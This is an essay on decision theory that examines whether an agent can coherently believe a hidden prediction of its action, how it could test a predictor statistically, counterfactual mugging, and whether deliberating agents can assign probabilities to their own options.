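With the envelope sealed, exactly one slip matches each policy. In general, let p be the prediction, s(p) what the agent sees before it acts, and π its policy. The prediction is correct if p = π(s(p)). If the agent sees the same thing, s₀, whatever the prediction is, this becomes p = π(s₀), which has exactly one solution for every policy. So an agent can believe "the slip is right, whatever policy I adopt" without contradiction, and both actions remain possible as far as it knows. The model proves only that the belief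 can be true, not that anyone could find the right slip.

The proof works only if the agent has the same information when choosing, whichever prediction the predictor made. Even with the envelope sealed, this condition fails if the agent can compute the prediction before acting, as Scriven's contrapredictive chooser does, or if the neighbour smiles whenever he has written "umbrella".

If an agent can read only a few of the predictions, it can still believe that most of them are right. Suppose one envelope in a hundred is transparent, and the agent takes the umbrella when it can't read the slip and does the opposite of what it reads when it can. The neighbour's best plan is to write "umbrella" every night, which makes him right 99% of the time. The agent can no longer believe that the slips are right every time whatever it does, but it can believe that they are right 99% of the time.

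The agent's knowledge of its own method can also reveal the prediction. Neal imagines that half of all choosers take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each using a random process. The predictor can tell the two groups apart, so it forecasts one-boxing for the 0.8 group and two-boxing for the other, and is right 80% of the time. But a chooser who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. She should still think that the forecast has an 80% chance of being right, and she should be certain that it is right if her random process tells her to take one box and wrong if it tells her to take both.

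Nozick excluded such choosers by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Without such a rule, a perfect predictor has to foresee the result of the random process too. The predictor might manage this for a person who "randomises" by adding up the digits of a phone number. If the process is truly unpredictable, the predictor can know at most that the agent will use it and the probability of each result.

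### Does a perfect predictor rule out choice?

One commenter told Taylor that there is no agency in a world with perfect predictors, because perfect prediction requires determinism and determinism excludes free will. The commenter thought an agent in such a world should ask what it is programmed to decide, since asking what it should decide makes no sense. Taylor replied that C never makes the agent take a different action from the one it tries to take, because whatever the agent does, C does too.

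A second commenter thought that this saved only an illusion of freedom, which arises because the agent can't predict itself. The commenter argued that the outside description of the agent overrides the agent's own, just as people who feel like a million dollars aren't millionaires if the money isn't in the bank. Taylor denied that the outside description takes priority. She compared the disagreement to physics, where two observers can measure different speeds for the same object and both be right relative to their own frames of reference. She also gave her own post as an example. Before she wrote it, she believed that it was not yet determined whether she would, and afterwards she believed that it was. She thinks both beliefs were true, because every description is made by someone at a particular time and place.

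The commenter answered that if determinism is true, the whole future is determined at every moment, so the earlier belief was false. He added that some things, such as the speed of light, are not relative even in relativity. Taylor then agreed that "determined" was a confusing word in her example and that "already happened" was clearer.

That change weakens her example considerably, because everyone agrees that a future action has not happened yet, and her opponent claimed that it is fixed anyway. But neither commenter found a contradiction in her account. The second correctly pointed out that a theory can be free of contradictions and still be false. That is an objection to believing Taylor's metaphysics, but a much weaker one to the claim that an agent can coherently believe both that it has options and that a sealed slip is correct.

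The commenters' argument also applies only in limited cases. A predictor that is right 99% of the time doesn't require determinism, and Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis because he doesn't see how one is possible in the real world, or how a chooser could be certain of facing one. Determinism doesn't guarantee a predictor either, because, as Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also point out, a being inside the universe can't gather all the information it would need. An agent could therefore be sure that its action is determined and still doubt that anyone has predicted it. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* gives deterministic laws themselves the status of predictors. In the small model, the laws and the distant past together would correspond to the sealed slip, although nobody wrote it.

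Taylor's appeal to standpoints resembles the idea, which *Prediction and Decision* (2026) attributes to Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate points of view that a person can't honestly combine. The paper argues against this idea using cases in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The man who orders coffee every morning seems to be such a case, since he both expects to order it and decides to. If such cases are as ordinary as they look, Taylor can't rely on a general ban on predicting one's own decisions. Her consistency argument doesn't need one, because it requires only that an agent inclined to contradict a prediction not learn of it in time to do so.

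### Drescher's determined chooser

Gary Drescher defends the opposite view in his book *Good and Real*. He thinks that everything a machine will do is "inalterably determined" once it starts, but that it may still make real choices. A machine is a "choice machine" if we can assess its actions against its goals by asking what goal it was pursuing, whether another action would have achieved that goal, and whether it would have acted differently if it had believed something else. A robot that takes an umbrella because it expects rain passes this test, since it would have left the umbrella behind if it had expected sun.

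*Decision and foreknowledge* likewise assumes that facts about the future are just as fixed as facts about the past, then sets out a theory of how to choose among the available acts. A forum post called *Decisions are not about changing the world* goes further, comparing people to passengers who feel as if they were driving. It holds that making a decision is only discovering which possible world one lives in. With a perfect predictor, there is no possible world in which a two-boxer wins, so Newcomb's problem becomes trivial. Unlike Drescher's account, the passenger analogy makes it sound as if deliberation has no effect. The robot takes the umbrella partly because it compared wet and dry, even if something earlier caused it to make that comparison.

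Taylor calls Drescher's account an outside view of agency and her own an inside view. She starts from the agent's ability to act and defines causes and physical laws in terms of it, while he starts from physics and explains choice within it. She doubts that the two views would ever predict different experimental results, so observation is unlikely to settle which is right. Drescher could also accept the small model as it stands. He would say that only one of the matching pairs of slip and action will ever happen, and that the agent doesn't know which.

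Drescher shows that we can assess a determined system as a chooser. But his test includes claims about actions the system didn't take, and a determinist has to explain what makes "it would have got wet without the umbrella" true if the system was never going to leave the umbrella behind. Taylor says in *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* that in a deterministic world, theories can't meaningfully predict what would have happened in a single situation. A determinist can still test theories by creating several situations, but has to assume that the situations are alike in the relevant ways.

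Taylor's account also has a difficulty. "I effectively run on C" covers every policy the agent could adopt, but C follows one program, and a deterministic program gives only one output for any history of inputs. Suppose that this morning the output will be "umbrella". If the agent can still leave the umbrella behind, doing so would mean that either C hadn't followed its program or the agent hadn't run on C. So for one of its options, the agent can't assume both that C will match its action and that C's program is fixed. It doesn't know which option this is, so it doesn't notice the conflict. The same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem, where evidential theorists hold the match between prediction and action fixed and causal theorists hold the prediction fixed. Taylor has therefore shown that this ignorance keeps the agent from noticing a conflict in its beliefs, but not that its options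 are open in any sense that Drescher would deny.

### How the predictor makes the prediction

The model doesn't specify how the neighbour arrived at what he wrote. Neal thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted so long because people haven't pictured a concrete method of prediction, and he compares two such methods.

A predictor can sort people into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and look up how others in the same category have chosen. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, has called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will face. Neal replies that this version needs only money, data and loose ethical standards, because groups of people differ on average in almost everything, and it would be a coincidence if they didn't differ in how they choose. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who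 differ in their churches, books and food. A predictor there might reach an accuracy of 0.8 using church membership lists or library records, and a participant would have no idea which facts about her the predictor had used.

A prediction based on an agent's category may not stay hidden, even in a sealed box. The philosophy student in the game-show story could work out the oracle's forecast from what her fellow students usually do. Neal changes the story so that she has only just started her degree, used to be a military intelligence officer, and has not heard what other students think. She can no longer infer the forecast, but she may decide that she is so unlike other philosophy students that the oracle's record with them doesn't apply to her. To rely on a prediction by category, an agent must not know how its category tends to choose, and must have no reason to think itself an exception.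 High accuracy helps with the second requirement, because an agent can much more easily suspect that it is among the 10% whom a 90% accurate predictor gets wrong than among the 0.01% whom a 99.99% accurate predictor gets wrong.

Neal also describes an "impersonal" version in which nobody examines the participant. The opaque box holds the million if most people in some population, such as the adults of Toronto, would take one box. Participants know that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice. Someone who considers herself a typical Torontonian should think that her choice has an 80% chance of matching the majority's. So she can have good reason to believe that the contents of the box match her choice, even though no one has predicted what she will do.

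A predictor that only sorts people into categories has limited accuracy, because a participant's choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back to her or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal thinks that a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9999 would have to measure her brain and body in great detail and then, before she starts deliberating, simulate her deliberation, including the room and the pencil. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of her physical state, and whether a coarser copy would be good enough is an open empirical question. He guesses that a coarser copy would produce a very similar conscious being, but that for some people this being would often choose differently from the original person.

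Neal next assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together and not on what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the participant would then be conscious and have the same thoughts about the two boxes as she does. A participant who knows how the predictor works can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and he gives each possibility a probability of one half.

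She therefore can't be sure that anyone has predicted her action. If she is the original, the predictor has already made its prediction, but if she is the simulation, there is no prediction yet and her choice will become it. She can be sure only that her choice and her counterpart's will probably agree. Neal concedes that this uncertainty may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, which require her to know that the boxes were filled before she chose. If it does, he concludes, no predictor can achieve near-perfect accuracy within the rules.

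If the case is allowed, the payoffs to the original participant are as follows:

| | You are the original, and the simulation took one box | You are the original, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the original will take one box | You are the simulation, and the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
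| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes no longer dominates, because it gains $1,000 if you are the original but loses $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. With equal probabilities, a causal theorist should expect one-boxing to be better by $499,500. An evidential theorist also treats the choice as evidence about the counterpart's choice and gets a difference of $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. Both theorists therefore recommend taking one box, whereas Neal thinks taking both is right when the predictor uses categories.

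The result also requires the simulation to be conscious and to care how much money the original gets. If it doesn't care, a participant should choose as if she were the original, so both theories give their usual recommendations. If it isn't conscious, a conscious participant knows she is the original, and Neal would treat the prediction like one based on categories.

A variation of the problem is evidence against treating the original and the simulation as one person making one choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and that all four participants randomise independently with the same probability of taking one box. If they always take one box, the original gets exactly $1,000,000. If they each take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, the original can expect eight cents more, because it occasionally takes both boxes when most of the simulations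 have taken one and the predictor has filled the opaque box. If all four had to choose alike, randomising would bring no gain.

The agent in Taylor's argument is much easier to copy than a person. Neal notes that if the participant is an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer, in an artificial environment, a predictor could duplicate its state exactly, run the duplicate on a faster machine and get a perfect prediction. He doesn't assume that the right choice for such a participant is the same as for a human, and he leaves open whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or one. On Taylor's account, the agent doesn't need to wonder which computer it is on, because it effectively runs on both until their inputs differ, which happens when one of them opens the box.

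## What would show an agent that it is not being predicted?

Suppose the agent opens the neighbour's envelope every evening and compares the slip with what it did that morning. A single mismatch would disprove the belief that the slips are always right. The agent learns very little from a single match, because a neighbour who tossed a coin to decide what to write would also be right half the time.

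Even a mismatch counts against the neighbour only if the agent is reading the right slip. Taylor calls an assumption of this kind a "bridge condition". In her example of a terminal that takes numbers and prints answers, the bridge condition is that the terminal is connected to the function the agent wants to test. For the envelope, it is that the neighbour wrote this slip before the agent left the house. The timing matters most when the slips match, because a neighbour who fills in the slip after watching the agent leave will always be right without predicting anything.

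In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the boxes but not the prediction. If it takes only the opaque box and finds a million dollars, its belief "if I take only the opaque box, it is full" has passed a test. But the predictor may have foreseen this choice, or a sponsor may fill the box for every visitor, so the agent has learned nothing about its other belief, "if I take both boxes, the opaque box is empty". If it takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, the predictor is not perfect, provided that it follows the stated rule for filling the box.

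### Ten matches in a row

The agent can learn more by playing many rounds. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that the predictor is right 99% of the time or that the predictor guesses by tossing a coin. A correct prediction has a probability of 0.99 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the accurate predictor by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Each wrong prediction multiplies them by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02.

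| Record so far | Odds that the evidence gives the accurate predictor over the coin guesser |
|---|---|
| 1 match | 1.98 to 1 |
| 10 matches | 926 to 1 |
| 10 matches and 1 miss | 18.5 to 1 |
| 10 matches and 2 misses | 0.37 to 1 |
| 5 matches and 5 misses | about 1 to 10 million |

The agent needs six more matches to make up for one miss. It must also multiply these figures by the odds it started with. If it began by thinking the coin guesser was a thousand times more likely, ten matches bring it to roughly even odds. It needs 21 matches to get there if it began at a million to one.

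Telling a perfect predictor from a 99% accurate one takes much longer, because each match favours the perfect predictor by a factor of only 1/0.99. The agent would need 299 consecutive matches to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of perfection, though a single miss would rule it out.

No record strictly refutes the belief that "this predictor is right 99% of the time", so here we have to loosen Taylor's definition of falsifiability and ask for a policy that would very probably produce strong evidence against the belief if it were false. If the predictor is actually guessing by flipping a coin, ten rounds are enough. It will make at least two mistakes 98.9% of the time, and even two mistakes in ten rounds are more than 10 times as likely from a coin flipper as from a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

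### Why the agent has to vary its choice

If the agent takes only the opaque box ten times and finds it full every time, it has good evidence against a coin guesser but none against a sponsor who always fills the box. The probability of ten full boxes is about 0.90 with a 99% accurate predictor and 1 with the sponsor, so the record slightly favours the sponsor over the predictor.

To distinguish a predictor from a sponsor, who fills the opaque box whatever the agent will choose, the agent has to take both boxes at least once and see whether the opaque one is empty. If the predictor is perfect, more rounds of one-boxing won't help, because the agent will find a full box every time on either hypothesis. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an occasional empty box will eventually rule out a sponsor who never fails, but not one who forgets to fill the box 1% of the time.

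How the agent varies its choice also matters. In the following illustration, the sponsor in effect always forecasts one-boxing, a mimic forecasts that the agent will repeat its previous choice, and a copier runs a copy of the agent's program before each round.

| How the agent chooses | Sponsor is right | Mimic is right | Copier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | always | always | always |
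| Alternates | half the time | never | always |
| Takes one box when the next digit of π is even | about half the time | about half the time | always |
| Tosses a truly random coin at the last moment | about half the time | about half the time | about half the time |

An agent can expose the sponsor and the mimic by alternating its actions, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict them as well as the copier does. If the agent instead uses the digits of π to choose its actions, they look random to someone who doesn't know its rule, so a long run of correct predictions is strong evidence that the predictor knows the rule or something equivalent.

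An agent can't learn whether someone can predict it by acting on a truly random coin, because the coin would defeat even a predictor that copies the agent. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses such a coin in a different problem, where Death predicts whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for him there. If the man has a fair coin that even Death can't predict, evidential decision theory tells him to use it, because it gives him a chance of escaping.

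Occasional random choices don't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability 0.9 in every round, using a process that nobody can foresee. The most accurate forecast is then "one box" every time, which is right in 90% of rounds. A predictor that knows everything about the agent would therefore fill the box every time, and so would the sponsor, so the agent couldn't tell them apart however many rounds it played.

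The agent's choices have to be predictable to someone who understands the agent but hard to guess for someone who doesn't. Random choices can meet both conditions if the agent makes them early enough. A commenter on *stuck exploration*, a forum post about agents that must learn from experience that they face a predictor, recommends that the agent randomise and commit to the result before each game starts. The predictor can then learn the result by examining the agent, but the sponsor can't, because the sponsor never examines it.

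### What the agent can test and what it does test

An agent with a truly random coin can't hold the belief "the hidden prediction will match my action, whatever policy I adopt" as a law. If it tosses the coin every morning to decide about the umbrella, one of the neighbour's slips will almost certainly be wrong before long, however good the neighbour is at predicting. The agent can therefore falsify the belief almost at will, much as it can falsify "I will take A". This problem didn't arise in the small model of the sealed envelope because all its policies were deterministic.

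The agent can restore the belief by restricting it to policies that don't use true randomness. But it has to choose this restriction beforehand, because otherwise it could explain away every mismatch by deciding afterwards that its choice must have been random.

An agent that always takes one box could take both, so its belief about the predictor is falsifiable even if the agent never tests it. It may have a good reason not to test it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an evidential agent expects to lose $979,000 by taking both boxes once. If it discovered that the opaque box was full whatever it chose, it would gain only $1,000 a round by taking both from then on. If it thinks these two hypotheses are equally likely, one test is worth the cost only if it expects nearly a thousand further rounds. A causal agent always takes both boxes, so it would have to give up $1,000 each time it tested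 what happens when it takes only one.

A successful test also applies only to the method the agent used to choose. If the agent followed the digits of π, the predictor may have worked out that rule but still be unable to predict what the agent would choose by thinking about the money. The agent could instead ask for different sums in each round and choose as it normally would. An evidential agent who thinks the predictor is 80% accurate would take one box when the prize is ten times the sure sum, and both when it is only 1.2 times the sure sum. A causal agent would make the same choice whatever the sums, so changing them wouldn't vary its choices.

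### Experiments that the predictor foresees

A good predictor may stop the agent from ever carrying out its test. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and takes it to town only if he predicts that it will pay him when they arrive. *stuck exploration* turns this into a repeated game by supposing that an agent left behind suffers a large loss but doesn't die.

Suppose the agent resolves not to pay the next time it is in town, to see what happens. A driver who predicts perfectly foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. The agent never gets to run its experiment, because its resolution stands until it reaches town, and the driver leaves it behind in every later round too.

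The post suggests tying experiments to the date. On days picked by a pseudo-random rule, the agent will refuse to pay if it is in town, and on other days it will pay. The driver predicts this and leaves it behind only on the refusal days. The agent never sees what happens when it refuses, but it can notice that it always pays when it is in town, and an evidential agent could infer that someone is probably predicting it. This evidence can be strong. If the driver ignored the agent's intentions and flipped a fair coin each day to decide whether to give it a lift, the chance that he would leave it behind on all of ten refusal days would be 1 in 1,024.

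### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker might at least reach the town and show what it would do there. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a problem in which the prediction matters only when the agent never gets the chance to make the predicted choice. A completely honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, and it will never meet Omega again.

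| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay on tails | gains $10,000 | loses $100 | gains $4,950 |
| Agent would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, an agent should hope that it is the kind that pays. After tails, paying costs the agent $100 and brings it nothing. An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega, but Nesov rules this out by keeping the game secret. If Omega predicts payers and refusers with equal accuracy, paying is better on average whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

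Taylor found that she could not state Omega's accuracy here as a falsifiable belief. The claim is that Omega pays on heads if and only if the agent would pay on tails. If the coin lands tails, the agent sees whether it pays when asked, but not what Omega would have done on heads. If the coin lands heads, the agent sees whether Omega pays, but is never asked to pay. No policy lets the agent see both its own response on tails and Omega's action on heads, so no policy could show the claim to be false.

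In Newcomb's problem, too, only one of two branches occurs, but each of the agent's two beliefs fully describes one branch, so the agent can test either belief on its own. The claim about Omega can't be split this way because it links what happens in one branch to what happens in the other.

An agent may not know its own policy well enough to tell whether Omega has made a mistake. If it has firmly resolved to refuse and then receives $10,000 on heads, Omega seems to have predicted wrongly. But a person can resolve to refuse and then give in when asked, and nobody has seen what this agent does when asked. If the agent is a program, someone could run a second copy and show it tails. This would be good evidence, but only if the copy does what the original would have done.

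Taylor's solution is to have the predictor make its prediction before tossing the coin, without telling the agent what it is if the coin leads to a request for money. Her version has the agent risk $10 for $1,000,000. With Nesov's sums, and supposing that Omega writes the prediction down, the agent can hold three beliefs:

- If the coin lands tails, the recorded prediction equals my choice.
- If the coin lands heads, I receive $10,000 if the record predicts that I would pay, and otherwise nothing.
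- If the coin lands tails, I lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing.

Each belief is about only one branch. If the coin lands tails, the agent can make its choice and then open the record. If it lands heads, the agent can compare the record with what Omega gave it. Both branches contain the same record because Omega wrote it before they split.

The agent still can't check whether the record was right in a round that landed heads. In a repeated game, though, it can check the tails rounds, which are a random sample of about half the total. If Omega can't foresee the coin, it can't predict carefully only in those rounds, so its accuracy there is a fair estimate of its accuracy in all rounds. Ten matches on tails favour a 99% accurate Omega over a random guesser by the same 926 to 1, as long as the agent varies its answers.

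### Before and after the toss

Even with beliefs that it can test, the agent chooses differently before and after the toss. If it chooses before the toss, it decides to pay, because it believes that Omega will predict this decision and reward it if the coin lands heads. If it chooses after seeing tails, it refuses, because it believes that paying would leave it $100 poorer. Both choices follow from Taylor's own decision rule, under which an agent takes the option that its beliefs imply will bring the most reward. She calls this a dynamic inconsistency. An agent can't avoid it by planning to pay and changing its mind later, because an accurate Omega would predict the change of mind.

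Taylor suspects that the mistake is to picture an agent as having one linear life, with one observation and one action at each step, but she hasn't worked out an alternative. Updateless decision theory tells the agent to follow the policy that looked best before it made the observation, so the agent pays. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but notes that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

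The same work gives an equivalent problem without any mysterious predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she holds a low card, she can lose nothing by showing it. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice therefore does better on average by hiding her low cards, even though she would like to show them, and Bob needs only some understanding of how she plays.

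In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, people who would pay argue that if you want to be someone who does X when Y happens, you have to do X when Y happens. Those who would refuse reply that Y has now happened and the $10,000 is no longer available. One commenter offers a more familiar version, in which a lottery has two tickets left and one of them wins $10,000. You aren't there, so a friend buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people who answered thought you should repay him. Others objected that repaying a friend is an investment in the friendship, and that it isn't clear he would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

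Paying is much easier to defend when the offer is repeated. In a version that a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* attributes to Korff, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day, and the god's generosity depends on how the traveller would have treated a beggar. If the traveller tries both giving and refusing for a few months, he can see which policy leaves him richer. *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* also finds that paying is optimal for an agent that faces Omega repeatedly. But Nesov stipulates that the offer is made only once, so these results don't show whether his agent should pay after seeing tails.

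### Does the belief have to be falsifiable?

Taylor uses falsification to give claims a precise meaning where they can have one, but she allows agents to hold beliefs that they can't falsify. This seems right, because a ban on such beliefs would exclude reasonable ones. For example, if the neighbour burns one slip in ten unread, and the other nine always match, the agent has good reason to think that the burned ones matched too.

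*The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) explains how evidence can support a claim that nobody can check. In its model, a reasoner gives weights to hypotheses and discards those that conflict with what has happened. To judge what would have happened otherwise, the reasoner uses the remaining hypotheses that also apply to the other course of events. We can be sure that a hand would have burned if put in the fire, because "objects put in fire burn" has survived many tests. We have almost no idea what would have happened without gravity, because no tested hypothesis covers the case. Our confidence about what would have happened if the United States government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 lies somewhere in between.

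By this standard, the agent's belief about Omega can be more or less secure. After hundreds of matching records on tails, "Omega would have paid me on heads" is nearly as secure as the claim about the hand. Without any record, it is closer to the claim about gravity.

Di Tillio and colleagues also prove that a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of its beliefs can't improve its predictions by treating well-supported counterfactuals as extra data, because it could already use the hypotheses that support those counterfactuals to make predictions. They think counterfactuals may still help reasoners with limited powers.

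Many decisions don't require claims that link two branches. Suppose half of all patients lose their headache within an hour if they take aspirin, and half do if they take nothing. Aspirin may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prolong the headaches of the other half. Nobody can both take and not take it on the same occasion, so a trial that compares two groups can't distinguish these possibilities. A patient who only wants the best chance of relief doesn't need to know which is true. But Omega's payment depends on such a link, so an agent deciding whether to be a payer can't ignore it.

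It is therefore too strict to require that every belief about a predictor be falsifiable, but reasonable to require it of the general hypothesis that the predictor is accurate. This requirement protects the agent from made-up predictors. One commenter under Nesov's post describes "No-mega", who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega were as common as Omega, refusing would be the better policy. Nesov's defenders answer that Omega's existence is a premise of the problem, which settles the matter in the thought experiment but not for an agent that has to find out whom it is dealing with.

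Another commenter announced that he was Omega, that the coin had landed tails, and that each reader owed him $100. Someone replied that he had given them no reason to believe him. Suppose that some of the strangers who make this offer are frauds who always report tails and never pay anyone, while the rest are honest and predict perfectly. Paying is the better policy if fewer than 98% of these strangers are frauds. Most people who get such a request from a stranger would estimate that more than 98% are.

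## Can an agent give its own options probabilities while it is choosing?

The agent can learn by testing its neighbour that the slips are right 99% of the time, but this doesn't tell it how likely it is to take the umbrella tomorrow. The neighbour may well put that probability at 80%. Philosophers have disagreed for almost fifty years about whether the agent can assign such a probability itself while it is still choosing. The question matters for prediction because an agent that expects the slip to match its action seems unable to assign a probability to one without assigning one to the other.

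A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and an act credence is the credence an agent gives to an option while it is still choosing. The slogan of those who reject act credences is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn defended this thesis in 1977, and Isaac Levi has defended it at greatest length. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions:

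- Weak thesis: an agent gives none of the options it is choosing among a probability of 0 or 1.
- Strong thesis: it gives none of them any probability at all.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks this weak thesis is slightly too strong, because a probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, an endless run of heads has probability 0 but is still logically possible. His own weak thesis is that the agent's firm beliefs must not rule out any of its options.

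Both versions cover only the choice the agent is making now. The agent can still think it 70% likely that it will take the bus next Tuesday, and the neighbour can still have a credence about what the agent will do this morning. The crowding-out thesis doesn't limit what others can predict. The 2019 post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers a bolder claim, closer to Scriven's, that even someone with full information can't always predict a free agent that never randomises.

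### Tickets on one's own action

Spohn's main argument relies on a standard way to measure credences. If an agent would pay up to 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and would sell the ticket for the same price, its betting rate for rain is 0.45. Many theorists identify this rate with the agent's credence. For modest sums, the rate doesn't depend on the size of the payoff, so the same agent would pay up to $4.50 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains.

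Suppose the agent is choosing between walking, which it values at 10, and taking the bus, which it values at 9. Someone offers it a ticket that pays 1 if it walks. The agent should buy the ticket at any price below 1. At 0.99, for example, buying it and walking is worth 10.01, while walking without a ticket is worth 10. A ticket that pays 1 if the agent takes the bus is not worth buying at any positive price, because buying it and taking the bus is worth 10 minus the price, which is less than walking without a ticket. For tickets this small, the agent's betting rate is 1 for walking and 0 for the bus.

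Larger tickets on the bus give a different result:

| Ticket on the bus | Price divided by payout | Value of buying it and taking the bus | Does the agent buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1, costs 0.10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | no |
| Pays 1, costs 0.60 | 0.6 | 9.4 | no |
| Pays 5, costs 3 | 0.6 | 11 | yes |
| Pays 50, costs 45 | 0.9 | 14 | yes |

Suppose an agent values walking 1 more than taking the bus, and is offered a ticket that costs 3 and pays 5 if it takes the bus. It buys the ticket and takes the bus, as it would with any such ticket whose payout exceeds its price by more than 1. It therefore refuses one ticket priced at 0.1 of its payout and buys another priced at 0.9, which would make no sense for bets on rain. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on one's own action merely adds a reward to one of the options. The agent's response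 shows which option it prefers with the reward added, but not how likely it thought that option was.

Spohn concluded that agents have no credences for their own options. Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes the agent is sure it would take the bus once it had bought the ticket. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that it would walk anyway, out of habit, buying the third ticket is worth 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 7, or 9.8, so it should refuse. To be sure that it would take the bus, the agent must be sure that it will choose rationally. But an agent that can work out which choice is rational would then be certain of its choice, which the weak thesis rules out.

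The argument can do without this certainty. If the offer of a ticket makes the agent more likely to take the bus, the measurement changes what it is supposed to measure. But the same problem affects future actions. A ticket sold today on next Tuesday's bus gives the agent a reason to take that bus, so the agent would have no credence about taking it either, but Levi thinks it can have one. We could avoid the problem by imagining that the agent forgets the ticket as soon as it buys it. A defender of the strong thesis can answer that when the agent chooses the ticket and the action together, it has no time to forget.

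Rabinowicz concludes that credences and betting rates are less closely connected than they seem. Even bets on outside events can disturb a credence, because a stranger who offers to bet against your horse may know something about it. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (Eriksson and Rabinowicz 2013) concludes that a degree of belief can't be interpreted as a betting rate. This is the better reading of the walking example, because an agent can have a credence even if offering her a bet would change it, just as a bath has a temperature even if the thermometer would heat it. The betting argument establishes the strong thesis only for someone who defines credence as a willingness to bet.

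### A rule that never excludes anything

Levi uses betting rates for a different purpose. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has act credences, and they equal its betting rates.
2. Its betting rate for walking is 1, so it is certain that it will walk.
3. By the weak thesis, an option that the agent is certain it won't take is not available to it.
4. Walking is therefore its only available option.
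5. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the rule "take the best available option" never excludes anything.
6. A rule of choice should sometimes exclude an available option, so we should reject the supposition in step 1.

Levi does not think act credences, the probabilities an agent gives its own options, are contradictory. An agent could have them as long as it didn't use them to evaluate bets, but he thinks they would then be useless. It could also have them if it accepted that it never has more than one option.

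Rabinowicz disputes step 2. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will swerve, she shouldn't accelerate. In the same way, Rabinowicz argues, an agent can be willing to buy a ticket and walk without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that it will take the bus, a ticket on walking that costs 0.99 has an expected payout of 0.95. Levi answers that "buy the ticket and walk" is a single option under the agent's control, and that an agent that can't be sure of carrying it out is not deliberating about whether to walk.

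They describe different situations. An agent that buys its ticket at breakfast and leaves at nine may have plenty of reason for the doubt, while an agent that decides everything at once has none.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, disputes several of the other steps. A rational agent needn't be certain that it is rational, because its evidence about this is never conclusive. An agent can also be certain that it won't order the white wine and still be able to order it, so "available" in step 3 has an unusual meaning. And if the red and white wine are equally good, the agent may toss a fair coin, and should then give each option a credence of one half. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, doubts that this last case involves any deliberation.

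Hájek's most damaging objection is that an agent can be certain that it will choose the best option without yet knowing which option is best. It deliberates to find out. In the ticket example, we gave the agent the values 10 and 9 at the start, so it had nothing left to find out. An agent that is still working out whether it will rain does not have a betting rate of 1 on walking, so step 2 fails.

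### What a chooser knows about its own choice

Other arguments for the strong thesis appeal to agency. Huw Price has argued that an agent, from its own point of view, has no evidence about how it will choose. Hájek replies that it usually has more evidence than anyone else. It can remember its past choices, and it may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. If one of two universities raises its offer by $10,000, an agent choosing between them should think itself more likely to go there, even before it has decided. An agent can also compare how likely its options are without using numbers. Someone reading a menu can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

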